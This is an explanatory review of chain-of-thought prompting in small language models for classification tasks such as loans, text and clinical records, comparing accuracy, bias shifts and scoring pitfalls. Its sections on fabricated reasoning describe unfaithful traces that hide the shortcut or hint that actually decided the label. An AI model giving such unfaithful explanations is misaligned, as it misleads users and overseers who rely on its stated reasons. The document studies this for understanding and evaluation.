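# Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Small Language Models: Structured Classification and Fabricated Reasoning

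## Step-by-step prompting, small models and structured inputs

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting means instructing a language model to write reasoning steps before it answers. Researchers first showed its value with very large models on mathematical word problems. People now also use it with much smaller models and for classification tasks, such as approving or denying a loan or flagging a network record as an attack. It is then important to ask whether the written steps make a small model's labels more accurate, and whether they accurately describe why the model chose them.

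The effect of chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting on accuracy varies with the task and the model. Across 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found that CoT raised mean accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) reports that CoT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 37 percentage points on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about legal rulings. Even when a model gives a fluent justification, that is weak evidence that it used the justification to reach its answer.

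"Small" here means up to about 10 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) uses the same limit and estimates that a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one of 70 to 175 billion. But Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, count models of up to about 30 billion as small, and some studies include GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed.

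The task is structured classification, which means choosing one label from a fixed set for an input made of named fields. Because the set is fixed, the model has to commit to one label and cannot reply that two look reasonable, as Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025) point out in *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification*.

### One loan application, three prompts

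The application below and all the responses to it discussed later are invented. The permitted labels are "approve" and "deny", and the correct label in this example is "deny".

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Monthly income | 2,400 euros |
| Loan requested | 9,000 euros |
| Repayment period | 36 months |
| Time in current job | 6 years |
| Missed payments, past two years | 3 |

A language model reads text, so somebody first has to turn the row into text, a step known as serialisation. One version simply lists the fields ("Monthly income: 2,400 euros; loan requested: 9,000 euros; ..."). Another writes sentences:

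> The applicant earns 2,400 euros a month and requests a loan of 9,000 euros over 36 months. The applicant has spent 6 years in the current job and has missed 3 payments in the past two years.

*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and found that how the data was serialised affected the results.

After the serialised row comes the instruction, which can take three forms:

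- Direct prompting: "Classify this application as approve or deny. Reply with the label only."
- CoT prompting: "Classify this application as approve or deny. Think step by step, then give the label on the last line."
- Answer-first prompting: "Classify this application as approve or deny. Give the label on the first line and your reasons on the second."

Similar versions of all three appear in the literature. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses one template that requires exactly one label, and adds "Let's think step by step" for CoT. *Empowering Small Language Models with Factual Hallucination-Aware Reasoning for Financial Classification* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives models credit records and asks for the decision on the first line and the reasoning on the second. This is answer-first prompting, because the model has already printed the label when it writes what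 the paper calls reasoning.

### What the written steps do to the label

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Here x is the prompt, including the row, y is the label, and z is the reasoning trace, the text between the input and the final answer. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, direct prompting has one stage, which generates y, and CoT has two, which generate z and then y. Answer-first prompting reverses the order of these two stages.

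| Prompt | First draw | Second draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | y from p(y \| x) | none |
| CoT | z from p(z \| x) | y from p(y \| x, z) |
| Answer-first | y from p(y \| x) | z from p(z \| x, y) |

The problem starts with the term p(y | x, z), because the model predicts the label from both the row x and its own trace z. If the trace contains the sentence "The applicant has no missed payments" and a field in the row contradicts it, the model predicts the label from conflicting evidence.

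To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the model gives the correct label, "deny", 90% of the time after an accurate trace, but only 20% of the time after a trace with the false claim about missed payments. If a share q of its traces contain the false claim, its overall accuracy is 0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q, which is 83% when q is 10% and 69% when q is 30%. If the direct prompt yields "deny" 75% of the time, CoT helps in the first case and hurts in the second, with the break-even point at about 21%. CoT could therefore raise the same model's accuracy on some rows and lower it on others, depending on how often the model misreads them.

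Self-consistency, which means sampling several traces and taking the majority answer, reduces the effect of an occasional bad trace. In the 69% case, five independent traces would produce a majority for "deny" about 82% of the time. When most traces lead to the wrong label, voting makes the error more likely.

However, the formula doesn't require the label to depend on the trace, since p(y | x, z) could be nearly the same whatever z contains. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the method, by moving the reasoning after the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA solved 6.5% with direct prompting, 14.3% with reasoning before the answer and 6.1% with reasoning after it. Reasoning helped only when it came first, so it was affecting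 the answers. But this was a large model doing arithmetic, where a trace can carry intermediate sums that the answer needs, and it's not obvious that the result carries over to classifying a loan row.

On clinical inference, *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) suggests the opposite. It reports that CoT traces from six models, most of them large or of undisclosed size, often appeared to explain an answer already chosen. This impression comes from reading the traces, which can raise the suspicion but not confirm it.

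### False, illogical and unfaithful reasoning

"Fabricated reasoning" is an umbrella term for three different faults, and the loan application can show each of them.

If a row records three missed payments and the trace reads "The applicant has never missed a payment, so approve," the trace contains a factual error. "The applicant owns a home" would also be a factual error if no field supported it, even if none contradicted it. Anyone who has the row can catch errors of this kind.

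An explanation can state a correct fact but draw the wrong conclusion from it, as in "The applicant has missed three payments, which shows reliability, so approve." This is a logical inconsistency, meaning that the reason does not support the label given. Yuan and colleagues distinguished logical inconsistencies from factual errors in their 2025 study of real German credit records, which used three models of 2 to 3.8 billion parameters. They marked a whole explanation as faulty if even one sentence was false. *TLRD* (2026), a method for training models to explain predictions about table rows, includes two similar checks, on whether the cited numbers are correct and whether the explanation supports the prediction.

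A reasoning trace is unfaithful if it does not reflect what determined the answer. This is hardest to detect when every statement in the trace is true, the logic holds and the label is correct. Suppose a model writes, "The applicant has missed three payments, which is a bad sign, so deny," but it denies every application with a 36-month repayment period and would have denied this one even with a spotless payment record. Rereading the trace would not reveal the problem. Somebody would have to change the missed-payments field to zero, run the model again and check whether the label changes.

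*Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors for Complex Computational Phenotyping* (2025), a study of models that identify patients' conditions from clinical records, lists several forms of unfaithfulness. A model may take a shortcut or follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in its explanation. It may also favour one label because all the worked examples in the prompt had that label.

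A reasoning trace can be false but faithful, or true but unfaithful. For example, if a model writes "no missed payments" about an applicant who has missed some, and approves the loan *because* it wrote that, the trace is false but faithful.

A correct label also doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, since a random choice between "approve" and "deny" is right half the time. When Wei and colleagues read 50 LaMDA traces that ended in correct GSM8K answers, they found that at most two had used faulty reasoning. They attributed this to the difficulty of guessing a free-form number, and warned that right answers from wrong reasoning were much more likely in multiple-choice and binary tasks.

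### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, and it overstates a model's skill when most cases belong to one class. If 77.8% of applicants are good risks, a model that approves everyone is 77.8% accurate.

The F1 score looks at one class at a time. For "approve", precision is the share of the model's approvals that are right, recall is the share of good applicants that it approves, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. For the constant "approve" model, with a as the share of good applicants, the sums go as follows:

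- For "approve", precision is a and recall is 1, so F1 is 2a/(1 + a).
- For "deny", the model finds nobody, so F1 is 0.
- Macro-F1 is therefore a/(1 + a), which for a = 0.778 comes to 0.438.

*Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) reports this exact pair of figures, 0.778 and 0.438, for Llama3-3B on German credit records, with a few solved examples in the prompt. If these are accuracy and macro-F1, they don't quite prove that the model gave the same answer every time, because any model that never correctly identifies a bad risk would show the same relation between the two scores. The difference hardly matters to a lender, since the model identifies no bad risks in either case.

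Balanced data does not remove the problem if a study reports F1 for only one class. In the answer-first experiment of Yuan and colleagues, Phi-3.5 (3.8B) and Gemma-2 (2B) both started with an F1 of 67.11 and a misclassification cost of 49. On 100 records split evenly between good and bad credit, those two numbers fit a model that answers "good credit" 99 times. Its accuracy would be 51% and its macro-F1 about 0.36. Guo and colleagues base their analysis on macro-F1 because it is more reliable when classes are unequal.

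Software has to find the label in a model's output before scoring it, and small models often make that difficult. When Srivastava and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions, human graders marked 93 of 100 answers correct, while a strict parser credited 3. In *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026), a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model invented a label for 124 of 228 structured records, and models built to reason wrote reasoning text into the output fields. A drop in accuracy under CoT may therefore reflect formatting failures rather than worse judgement. The legal study suggests that most models lost track of the multiple-choice format on CaseHOLD while writing out their steps.

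### The 100-billion-parameter threshold

The belief that small models cannot benefit from CoT goes back to the original paper. For most of their maths tests, Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, with or without written steps, and tried models from 350 million to 540 billion parameters. They concluded that CoT brought gains only at around 100 billion parameters, and that smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical chains of thought". A selection of their results, as percentages of problems solved, includes MAWPS, an easier set of word problems:

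| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, CoT | MAWPS, direct | MAWPS, CoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| PaLM, 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| PaLM, 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | 72.7 | 87.1 |
| PaLM, 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 79.2 | 93.3 |

Even here the threshold was only approximate. The 6.7B GPT-3 model got worse on all five maths sets, but PaLM 8B improved on four of them, by 1.5 to 4.3 points, and PaLM 62B tripled its GSM8K score. According to the paper, small models failed because they were weak at arithmetic and simple symbol manipulation, and often never reached an answer that software could read. That was true of small models in 2022, but training has since changed them.

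Better instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses, explains part of the change. It can't explain all of it, because the small GPT-3 models in the table were probably early instruction-tuned versions. Srivastava and colleagues tested 72 models and found that Qwen2.5 7B solved 91.8% of GSM8K, while Mistral 7B, which is nearly the same size, solved 54.8%. They attribute Qwen's higher score to its 18 trillion tokens of training text and its later training, which included reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good outputs). Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters reached 70.0%, compared with 56.9% for PaLM with 540 billion. The comparison is rough because the scoring methods differ, but the gap is wide.

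Developers also began to train small models on reasoning traces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the training method for the R1-Distill models, which start at 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, writes long solutions to a large set of problems. The developers keep the correct solutions and train a smaller model on them. At 7 billion parameters, this worked better on a maths benchmark than having the small model find its own strategies through reinforcement learning. By March 2026, VentureBeat was reporting that Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters scored 74.0 and 83.2 on problems from a Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament.

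This progress makes prompts harder to compare. On GSM8K, Srivastava and colleagues found that direct prompts matched or beat CoT prompts, and they suggest that recent models reason step by step even without being asked to. If a model writes out steps under a "direct" prompt, both conditions in the experiment use CoT. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, guarded against this by tracking where in the output the answer appeared.

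Their results also suggest that the benefit of CoT depends on the kind of task, not just the size of the model. In 110 papers that compared the two prompts, with models of many sizes, CoT added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average scores were 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without. Assessing a loan application involves both arithmetic, such as checking a monthly repayment against an income, and judgment, such as weighing three missed payments against six years in the same job.

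## Accuracy with and without written reasoning on texts and clinical records

Researchers measure how written reasoning affects accuracy by testing a model on the same items with both a direct prompt and a CoT prompt, then comparing the scores. In every comparison below, the CoT prompt has the model write its reasoning before the label. The inputs are mostly short texts and clinical notes, which rarely require arithmetic, so the results may not apply to numerical tables.

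The earlier literature gives little reason to expect a gain on such inputs. Sprague and colleagues screened 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and analysed 1,218 comparisons from 110 of them. They then ran their own comparisons on 20 datasets with 14 models of various sizes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, up to 95% of the total gain from CoT came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. For questions without mathematics, they found no feature that predicted when CoT would help. They also tested planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, separately from carrying it out, and found that CoT mainly improved the latter.

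### Four small models on five text datasets

Guo and colleagues built TextReasoningBench, published in March 2026, to test reasoning prompts on classification alone. Their four small models are Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-4o-mini (size undisclosed). The datasets are:

- AG News: 7,600 news items, sorted into four topics.
- TREC-QC: 500 questions, sorted into six classes by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a person, a place or a number.
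- SST-2: 872 sentences from film reviews, positive or negative.
- SemEval-2018: 784 tweets, ironic or not.
- iSarcasmEval: 1,400 tweets, sarcastic or not according to the people who wrote them.

Each model labelled each dataset five times with each prompt, without any solved examples. The table gives the mean macro-F1 with the direct prompt, then with CoT.

| Model | AG News | TREC-QC | SST-2 | SemEval-2018 | iSarcasmEval |
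| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.75 → 86.73 | 85.35 → 84.02 | 92.84 → 93.31 | 66.68 → 65.93 | 51.67 → 52.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 74.28 → 77.93 | 67.41 → 61.47 | 91.03 → 91.13 | 40.39 → 60.07 | 28.55 → 47.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.86 → 81.51 | 82.88 → 71.53 | 91.24 → 90.85 | 70.19 → 61.97 | 62.14 → 52.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.28 → 83.92 | 81.82 → 75.96 | 92.94 → 90.62 | 44.02 → 66.07 | 31.97 → 52.99 |

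CoT raised 11 of the 20 scores and lowered 9. All four models gained on AG News, and all four lost between 1.3 and 11.4 points on TREC-QC. Scores rose by an average of 2.5 points, but only because Gemma and Qwen gained roughly 19 to 22 points on both irony and sarcasm. The other 16 scores fell by an average of 2.0 points.

The five larger models, which include GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, do not look very different from the smaller ones overall. CoT raised 15 of their 25 scores, with an average gain of half a point. Size seems to matter most on TREC-QC, where four of the five larger models gained. An example from the paper's error analysis may show why CoT can fail there. The direct prompt correctly classified the question "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as "human", while CoT led to "description". A person might well choose "description" too, since the question does ask for one. The correct label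 depends partly on the dataset's conventions, which reasoning about the question doesn't reveal.

Guo and colleagues mostly describe these effects as relative changes, which are easy to misread because the same gain in points looks larger when a model starts with a lower score. On SemEval-2018, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70.19 to 61.97, a drop of 8.2 percentage points, or 11.7% of its starting score. Gemma rose from 40.39 to 60.07 on the same tweets, a gain of 19.7 points, or 49%. Its gain on iSarcasmEval was slightly smaller in points, at 18.8, but larger in relative terms, at 66%.

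### Better judgement or a different bias?

Guo and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with irony and sarcasm because it brings out implied meaning. If so, I'd expect all four models to improve, but Llama-3.1-8B got much worse on both datasets. The very low starting scores of Gemma and Qwen point to another explanation, a bias towards one label.

With the direct prompt, both models did worse than chance. Gemma classified 46.7% of the SemEval-2018 tweets and 28.6% of the iSarcasmEval tweets correctly, while Qwen got 49.1% and 32.1% right. Gemma's accuracy and macro-F1 on iSarcasmEval are both 28.55. If every output contained a readable label, these two figures can match only when a model gets equally many items of each class right. Gemma would then have been right on about 200 sarcastic tweets and 200 ordinary ones, and wrong on the other 1,000. If sarcastic tweets are also the minority,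 Gemma must have labeled most of the 1,400 tweets sarcastic.

CoT raised Gemma's accuracy to 50.1%, no better than chance. With CoT, all four models scored between 50% and 59% on iSarcasmEval, after starting between 29% and 78%. Llama-3.1-8B, by far the best without reasoning, lost 21 points. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) reports a similar convergence when models classified speech for signs of cognitive impairment. It used a more elaborate prompt than plain CoT, in which several imagined experts each develop a line of reasoning. Two 8B models rose from F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.57 to about 0.7, while a 3B model fell from 0.73 to about the same level.

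The overall scores can't show whether CoT improved the models' judgement or just shifted their bias. Counts of which labels changed can help distinguish the two, and *Reasoning’s Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) reports them for Llama-3-8B on two tasks. In the safety task, the model labels a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. In the support task, it reads a question, some source documents and an answer, and labels the answer "pass" if the documents support it and "fail" if they don't.

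| Llama-3-8B, direct prompt to CoT | Safety task | Support task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 14,022 | 14,878 |
| Errors corrected | 750 | 1,849 |
| New errors | 1,061 | 974 |
| Labels changed to "safe" or "pass" | 1,703 | 58 |
| Labels changed to "unsafe" or "fail" | 108 | 2,765 |

On each task, at least 94% of the model's changed answers changed in the same direction with CoT. When the model checked whether answers were supported, most changes were to "fail". With the direct prompt, it had passed about two thirds of the unsupported answers, so these changes corrected more errors than they caused, and accuracy rose by 5.9 points. On the safety task, most changes were to "safe". This removed 705 false alarms, but the model also missed 998 unsafe texts that it had previously caught, and accuracy fell by 2.2 points. Whether CoT helped therefore depended largely on which kind of errors the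 model had made with the direct prompt.

### When false alarms are expensive

A shift in bias is easy to produce without any reasoning. A classifier like this one gives each item a score, the probability of "unsafe", and flags the item if the score passes a threshold, normally 0.5. If it flags too many items, users can raise the threshold. How well the scores rank the items is a fairer test of the model's judgement because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

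Chegini and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). They also set the threshold so that the classifier flagged at most 1% of the safe texts, and counted the share of unsafe texts it still caught. The second measure matters to anyone for whom false alarms are expensive, such as a lender willing to turn away no more than one good applicant in a hundred. These are the results for their three small models without task-specific training, again with the direct prompt first and CoT second:

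| Task | Model | Accuracy, % | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Llama-3-1B | 54.5 → 65.8 | 0.801 → 0.733 | 21.7 → 3.6 |
| Safety | Llama-3-8B | 80.0 → 77.7 | 0.882 → 0.852 | 31.8 → 29.5 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 → 78.9 | 0.876 → 0.855 | 33.5 → 21.7 |
| Support | Llama-3-1B | 58.0 → 55.4 | 0.611 → 0.579 | 3.0 → 2.1 |
| Support | Llama-3-8B | 67.2 → 73.1 | 0.794 → 0.757 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
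| Support | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7 → 79.1 | 0.856 → 0.851 | 46.1 → 28.2 |

CoT raised accuracy in four of the six rows, but AUROC and recall fell in all six. In the first row, the 1B model with the direct prompt ranked a pair of texts correctly 80% of the time but labelled only 54.5% of texts correctly, so its threshold must have been badly placed. CoT raised accuracy by 11 points but made the ranking worse. Moving the threshold might have raised accuracy as much or more without any written reasoning, though choosing the new threshold would require some labelled examples.

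Recall seems to drop mainly because of overconfidence. After reasoning, the models' scores bunch up near 0 and 1, so the errors look as certain as the correct answers and no threshold separates them well. Chegini and colleagues cut off a reasoning trace after each token and read the score at that point. For a harmless request to script a video about making money with AI tools, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average over many false alarms climbs in the same way, but the bunching of scores across all items is better evidence, because the average includes only traces that ended in a false alarm, where a rising score is to be expected.

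Asking Llama-3-8B for more balanced reasoning, by having it list the reasons for both labels before choosing, raised recall on one safety dataset only slightly, from 15.9% to about 21%, compared with 44.0% for the direct prompt. Averaging the scores from the two prompts worked better. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety task, averaging gave an accuracy of 79.2% and a recall of 34.3%, both slightly above the better of the two prompts.

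### Ninety-five models on clinical text

The largest comparison so far uses medical text. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts come from health records, case reports and online consultations. With one prompt, they told the models to give the answer with no explanation, and with the other, to write a detailed step-by-step analysis followed by the answer.

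With CoT, 82 of the 95 models scored lower. Each score is an average over several kinds of task, including classification, extracting drugs or diagnoses from a note, answering questions and writing summaries. Answers and summaries are scored by how many words and phrases they share with a reference text. The result therefore applies to clinical language tasks in general, and the loss on classification alone could be larger or smaller.

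Wu and colleagues also report that weaker models lost more. They divided the models into five tiers by their score with the direct prompt, and the top tier lost 5.8% of its score on average, against 9.9% for the bottom tier. Relative changes and point changes again give different results. Averaging the point changes in their full list of models gives a loss of about 2.4 points for the top tier and 1.7 for the bottom one, which started with much lower scores. Sorting the same list by size gives an average loss of about 1.6 points for models of up to 10 billion parameters, and 2.8 for the rest. So the study doesn't show that small models lose more points with CoT than large ones do.

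Thirteen models were more accurate with written reasoning, six of them with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gained the most, 2.2 points, which is well outside the margin of error. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. At the other end of the range, BioMistral-7B, a model specialised in medicine, lost 9.6 points.

The clinical study also tested Qwen3 models, which have a built-in "thinking" mode that their developers trained and users can switch on or off. With the direct prompt, turning thinking on raised Qwen3-8B's score from 33.9 to 40.0. Adding the step-by-step instruction lowered the score to 33.3 with thinking off and 37.1 with thinking on. *GTA* (2025) reports that thinking also improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy on all four of the paper's short-text datasets, from 80.4% to 90.0% on BBC news topics and by 2.3 to 6.9 points on emotions,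 product reviews and film reviews. The clinical study therefore doesn't show that reasoning hurts classification, at least for models whose developers trained them to reason.

#### Trace length and overlap with the record

To find out why CoT lowered the scores, Wu and colleagues sorted the items into ten groups by trace length and compared the two prompts within each group. They did this for four large models, GPT-4o and three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters. The loss from CoT grew with trace length. For GPT-4o, it rose from roughly 5% with the shortest traces to 15% with the longest, and for MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model, from 5% to 22%.

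Comparing the prompts on identical items only partly addresses the objection that models write more about harder cases. A model may both write more and make more errors when it has difficulty with a record, in which case shortening the trace would not improve accuracy. The analysis did not vary trace length, so it can't show whether longer traces cause errors or whether difficulty with the record causes both.

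A second analysis measured how closely the traces matched the record. The researchers used software to pick out the medical concepts in each, then calculated overlap and coverage. Suppose a record mentions pneumonia, cough, fever and diabetes, and the trace mentions pneumonia, cough and asthma. They share two of the five concepts mentioned, an overlap of 40%, and the trace includes two of the record's four, a coverage of 50%. The higher either measure was, the better the models scored and the less CoT lowered their scores. This fits the idea that a trace does harm when it drifts from the input, but it is also a correlation, and some records may be easier both to restate and to classify.

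In the clinical study, traces that ended in wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations for laboratory tests, such as "plt" for platelet count, while those that ended in right answers contained more names of diseases and treatments. This may be the study's most relevant finding for structured classification, because loan applications and network records consist largely of numbers and short codes.

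#### An audit of the traces

The same study also audits errors in the reasoning of GPT-4o and the three 70B-class models on three tasks, one predicting whether a patient would die and two diagnosing diseases. Another model, OpenAI's o3, checked each reasoning trace against the record and the correct answer, and marked three kinds of fault. The paper defines a hallucination as a claim that has no support in the record or is medically false, which counts as a factual error in this report. An omission leaves out something important from the record, and an incomplete trace breaks off or doesn't justify its answer.

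| Fault, % of traces | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | MeLLaMA-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | 7.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Omission | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 87.8 |
| Incomplete | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 96.8 |

A clinician noticed that some of the faulty traces treated a condition from the patient's history as a current one. The clinician also checked a random sample of 200 judgements and agreed with at least 97% of the faults that o3 had marked. That figure does not account for faults that o3 missed, so the true fault rates could be higher.

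The audit doesn't show that these errors caused the loss of accuracy. GPT-4o made the fewest factual errors, yet its accuracy fell 3.5 points with CoT across the 87 tasks, while Qwen2.5-72B made three times as many errors and lost 2.8 points. The comparison is loose, because the audit covers only three of those tasks. The audit also provides no direct evidence about small models, since the smallest model it covers has 70 billion parameters.

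CoT can improve a model's labels while making its explanations worse. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) compared prompts with and without CoT on nine models that classified memes, including versions of Kimi and Gemma. CoT raised the average macro-F1 by 2.2 points on hateful memes and by 7.9 points on Arabic propaganda, which had four labels. The average explanation-quality score fell on both datasets.

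### Laws, papers and insurance emails

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models in the Real World*, tested the smallest Llama models on the kind of text classification that companies do. They used EU legal documents with three labels, academic papers with eleven, and an insurer's email threads, where the model had to decide whether the latest message was a reminder. The table shows percentage accuracy with a direct prompt, with a few solved examples added, and with CoT.

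| Model | EU documents | Academic papers | Emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.0 / 38.7 / 46.3 | 18.6 / 13.2 / 18.1 | 50.0 / 48.8 / 50.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.6 / 50.6 / 34.1 | 31.4 / 47.1 / 36.5 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 / 49.4 / 50.3 | 55.4 / 45.6 / 65.0 | 50.0 / 53.0 / 51.4 |

Li and colleagues recommend CoT for the 8B model and solved examples instead of CoT for the 1B and 3B models. Their results support the advice for the 8B model better than the advice for the smaller models. With the 8B model, CoT beat the direct prompt by 28.7 points on EU documents and by 9.6 on academic papers, though the direct score on EU documents was below the one in three expected from guessing. With the 1B model, CoT was the best of the three prompts on EU documents, and solved examples lowered accuracy on academic papers. Only the 3B model's results clearly fit the advice.

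The email results don't show whether written reasoning affects accuracy, because no prompt got any of the three models above 53%. With the direct prompt, the 3B and 8B models both had an accuracy of 50.0% and an F1 of 0.333, exactly what a model gets on a balanced two-label test by giving the same answer every time. When the researchers added a small classification layer to the 3B model and trained it on about 2,000 labelled emails, accuracy rose to 96.0%. On all three datasets, the difference between prompts was small compared with what a company could gain by labelling some data.

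*Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering* (2026) also found that solved examples consistently helped models sort short descriptions of software changes into types such as bug fix or new feature. CoT did not, which the paper attributes to such labels depending on recognising patterns rather than on reasoning in steps.

### How the test can create or hide an effect

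Whether CoT helps a model can depend on choices that have little to do with reasoning, such as whether the prompt includes solved examples. When Guo and colleagues added four solved examples to Qwen3-8B's prompts, both with and without CoT, the effect of CoT on AG News went from a gain of 5.6 points to a loss of 1.1, and on TREC-QC from a loss of 5.9 to a gain of 7.6. Reasoning may have stopped hurting on TREC-QC because the examples taught the model the dataset's conventions. CoT still helped on irony and sarcasm, with gains of 17.5 and 20.8 points.

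#### Unreadable answers

Suppose a model chooses the right label 80% of the time with or without CoT, but 5% of its CoT outputs don't state the label in the required form. If those outputs are marked wrong, its measured accuracy with CoT falls to 76%, and the four-point drop looks like an effect of reasoning even though formatting caused it.

Unreadable outputs can also lower scores under the direct prompt, which makes CoT look more helpful than it is. On ContractNLI, a test of whether a contract supports a given statement, *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* reports a gain of 43.8 points from CoT for the Nemotron model. The paper attributes this gain to unreadable outputs under the direct prompt, which the more structured CoT format happened to fix. On the same task, CoT lowered the scores of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

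Readers can sometimes tell from the published scores that some outputs had no readable label. If a test has two labels and the software finds one of them in every output, macro-F1 can't be higher than accuracy. Yet for Qwen3-8B on SST-2 with the direct prompt, Guo and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.11 and a macro-F1 of 92.94, most likely because roughly 2% of the outputs had no readable label. The apparent loss from CoT on this dataset is similarly small, at 2.3 points in macro-F1 and 1.5 in accuracy.

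There are two good ways to guard against this. Sprague and colleagues adapted their parser to each model and dataset until few outputs were unreadable. Chegini and colleagues avoided parsing. They supplied the opening of the answer themselves, after the trace if there was one, and read off the probabilities of the two permitted labels, so formatting can't explain their results.

#### Token limits and randomness

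A limit on output length affects only the prompt that produces long outputs. Guo and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, and a reasoning trace that ran past the limit would have ended without a label. They also tested a version with longer reasoning and a limit of 2,048 tokens on Qwen3-8B. On TREC-QC, it scored 83.6, compared with 76.0 for ordinary CoT and 81.8 for the direct prompt. Both the instructions and the limit changed, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

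Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, is a more serious concern. Guo and colleagues used a high temperature of 0.9 throughout to keep conditions equal. But a direct answer takes only a few random draws, while a trace can take hundreds, any of which can lead it to a wrong answer. Their results with self-consistency suggest that this happened. On TREC-QC, majority voting raised Llama-3.1-8B from 71.5 to 82.9, matching its direct score, and Gemma-3-4B from 61.5 to 70.5, three points above its direct score. For these two models, much of the apparent harm from reasoning probably came from relying on a single random trace. Voting didn't help everywhere, and it erased about half of Gemma's gain on sarcasm.

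The clinical study and the one by Sprague and colleagues avoided this by always having the model pick the most probable token, so randomness can't explain why 82 of 95 models lost points on clinical text.

#### Wording and computation

In the clinical study, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the prompts mattered. They wrote four more pairs of prompts and reran the comparison on four models of 70 billion parameters or more. CoT lowered the score in all 20 cases, but the size of the loss depended on the wording. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, lost 1.5 points with one pair and 3.3 with another. The study did not repeat this check on small models, where the average loss was only 1.6 points and a difference of that size could turn a loss into a gain.

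CoT uses more computation than a direct prompt, which gives it an advantage in a paired comparison. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair test would give both the same compute budget, for instance by combining the answers to several direct prompts. By that standard, the small gains in these studies look even weaker. Guo and colleagues measured macro-F1 per token, and the direct prompt scored higher in 18 of the 20 combinations of small model and dataset.

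Finally, a model that scores low with a direct prompt may still be able to find the answer without writing out its reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas adjusted the hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network from which it predicts the next token, once at the end of the direct prompt and then let the model generate a short answer. Mean accuracy across their 25 tasks rose to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B and 86% for Qwen 2.5 7B, higher than with CoT and with a tenth of the tokens. The method can't be used as a classifier, because they built a separate adjustment for each question from states they had already sorted by whether they led to the correct answer. But the result suggests that CoT helps on these tasks partly by putting the model in a better state to answer from, and that a model could in principle reach such a state without a written trace.

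## Tables and numerical records

A loan application or a network record gives a model little more than field names and numbers. Whether written reasoning can help the model label such records depends partly on how well it labels them without reasoning.

### Labelling a row without reasoning

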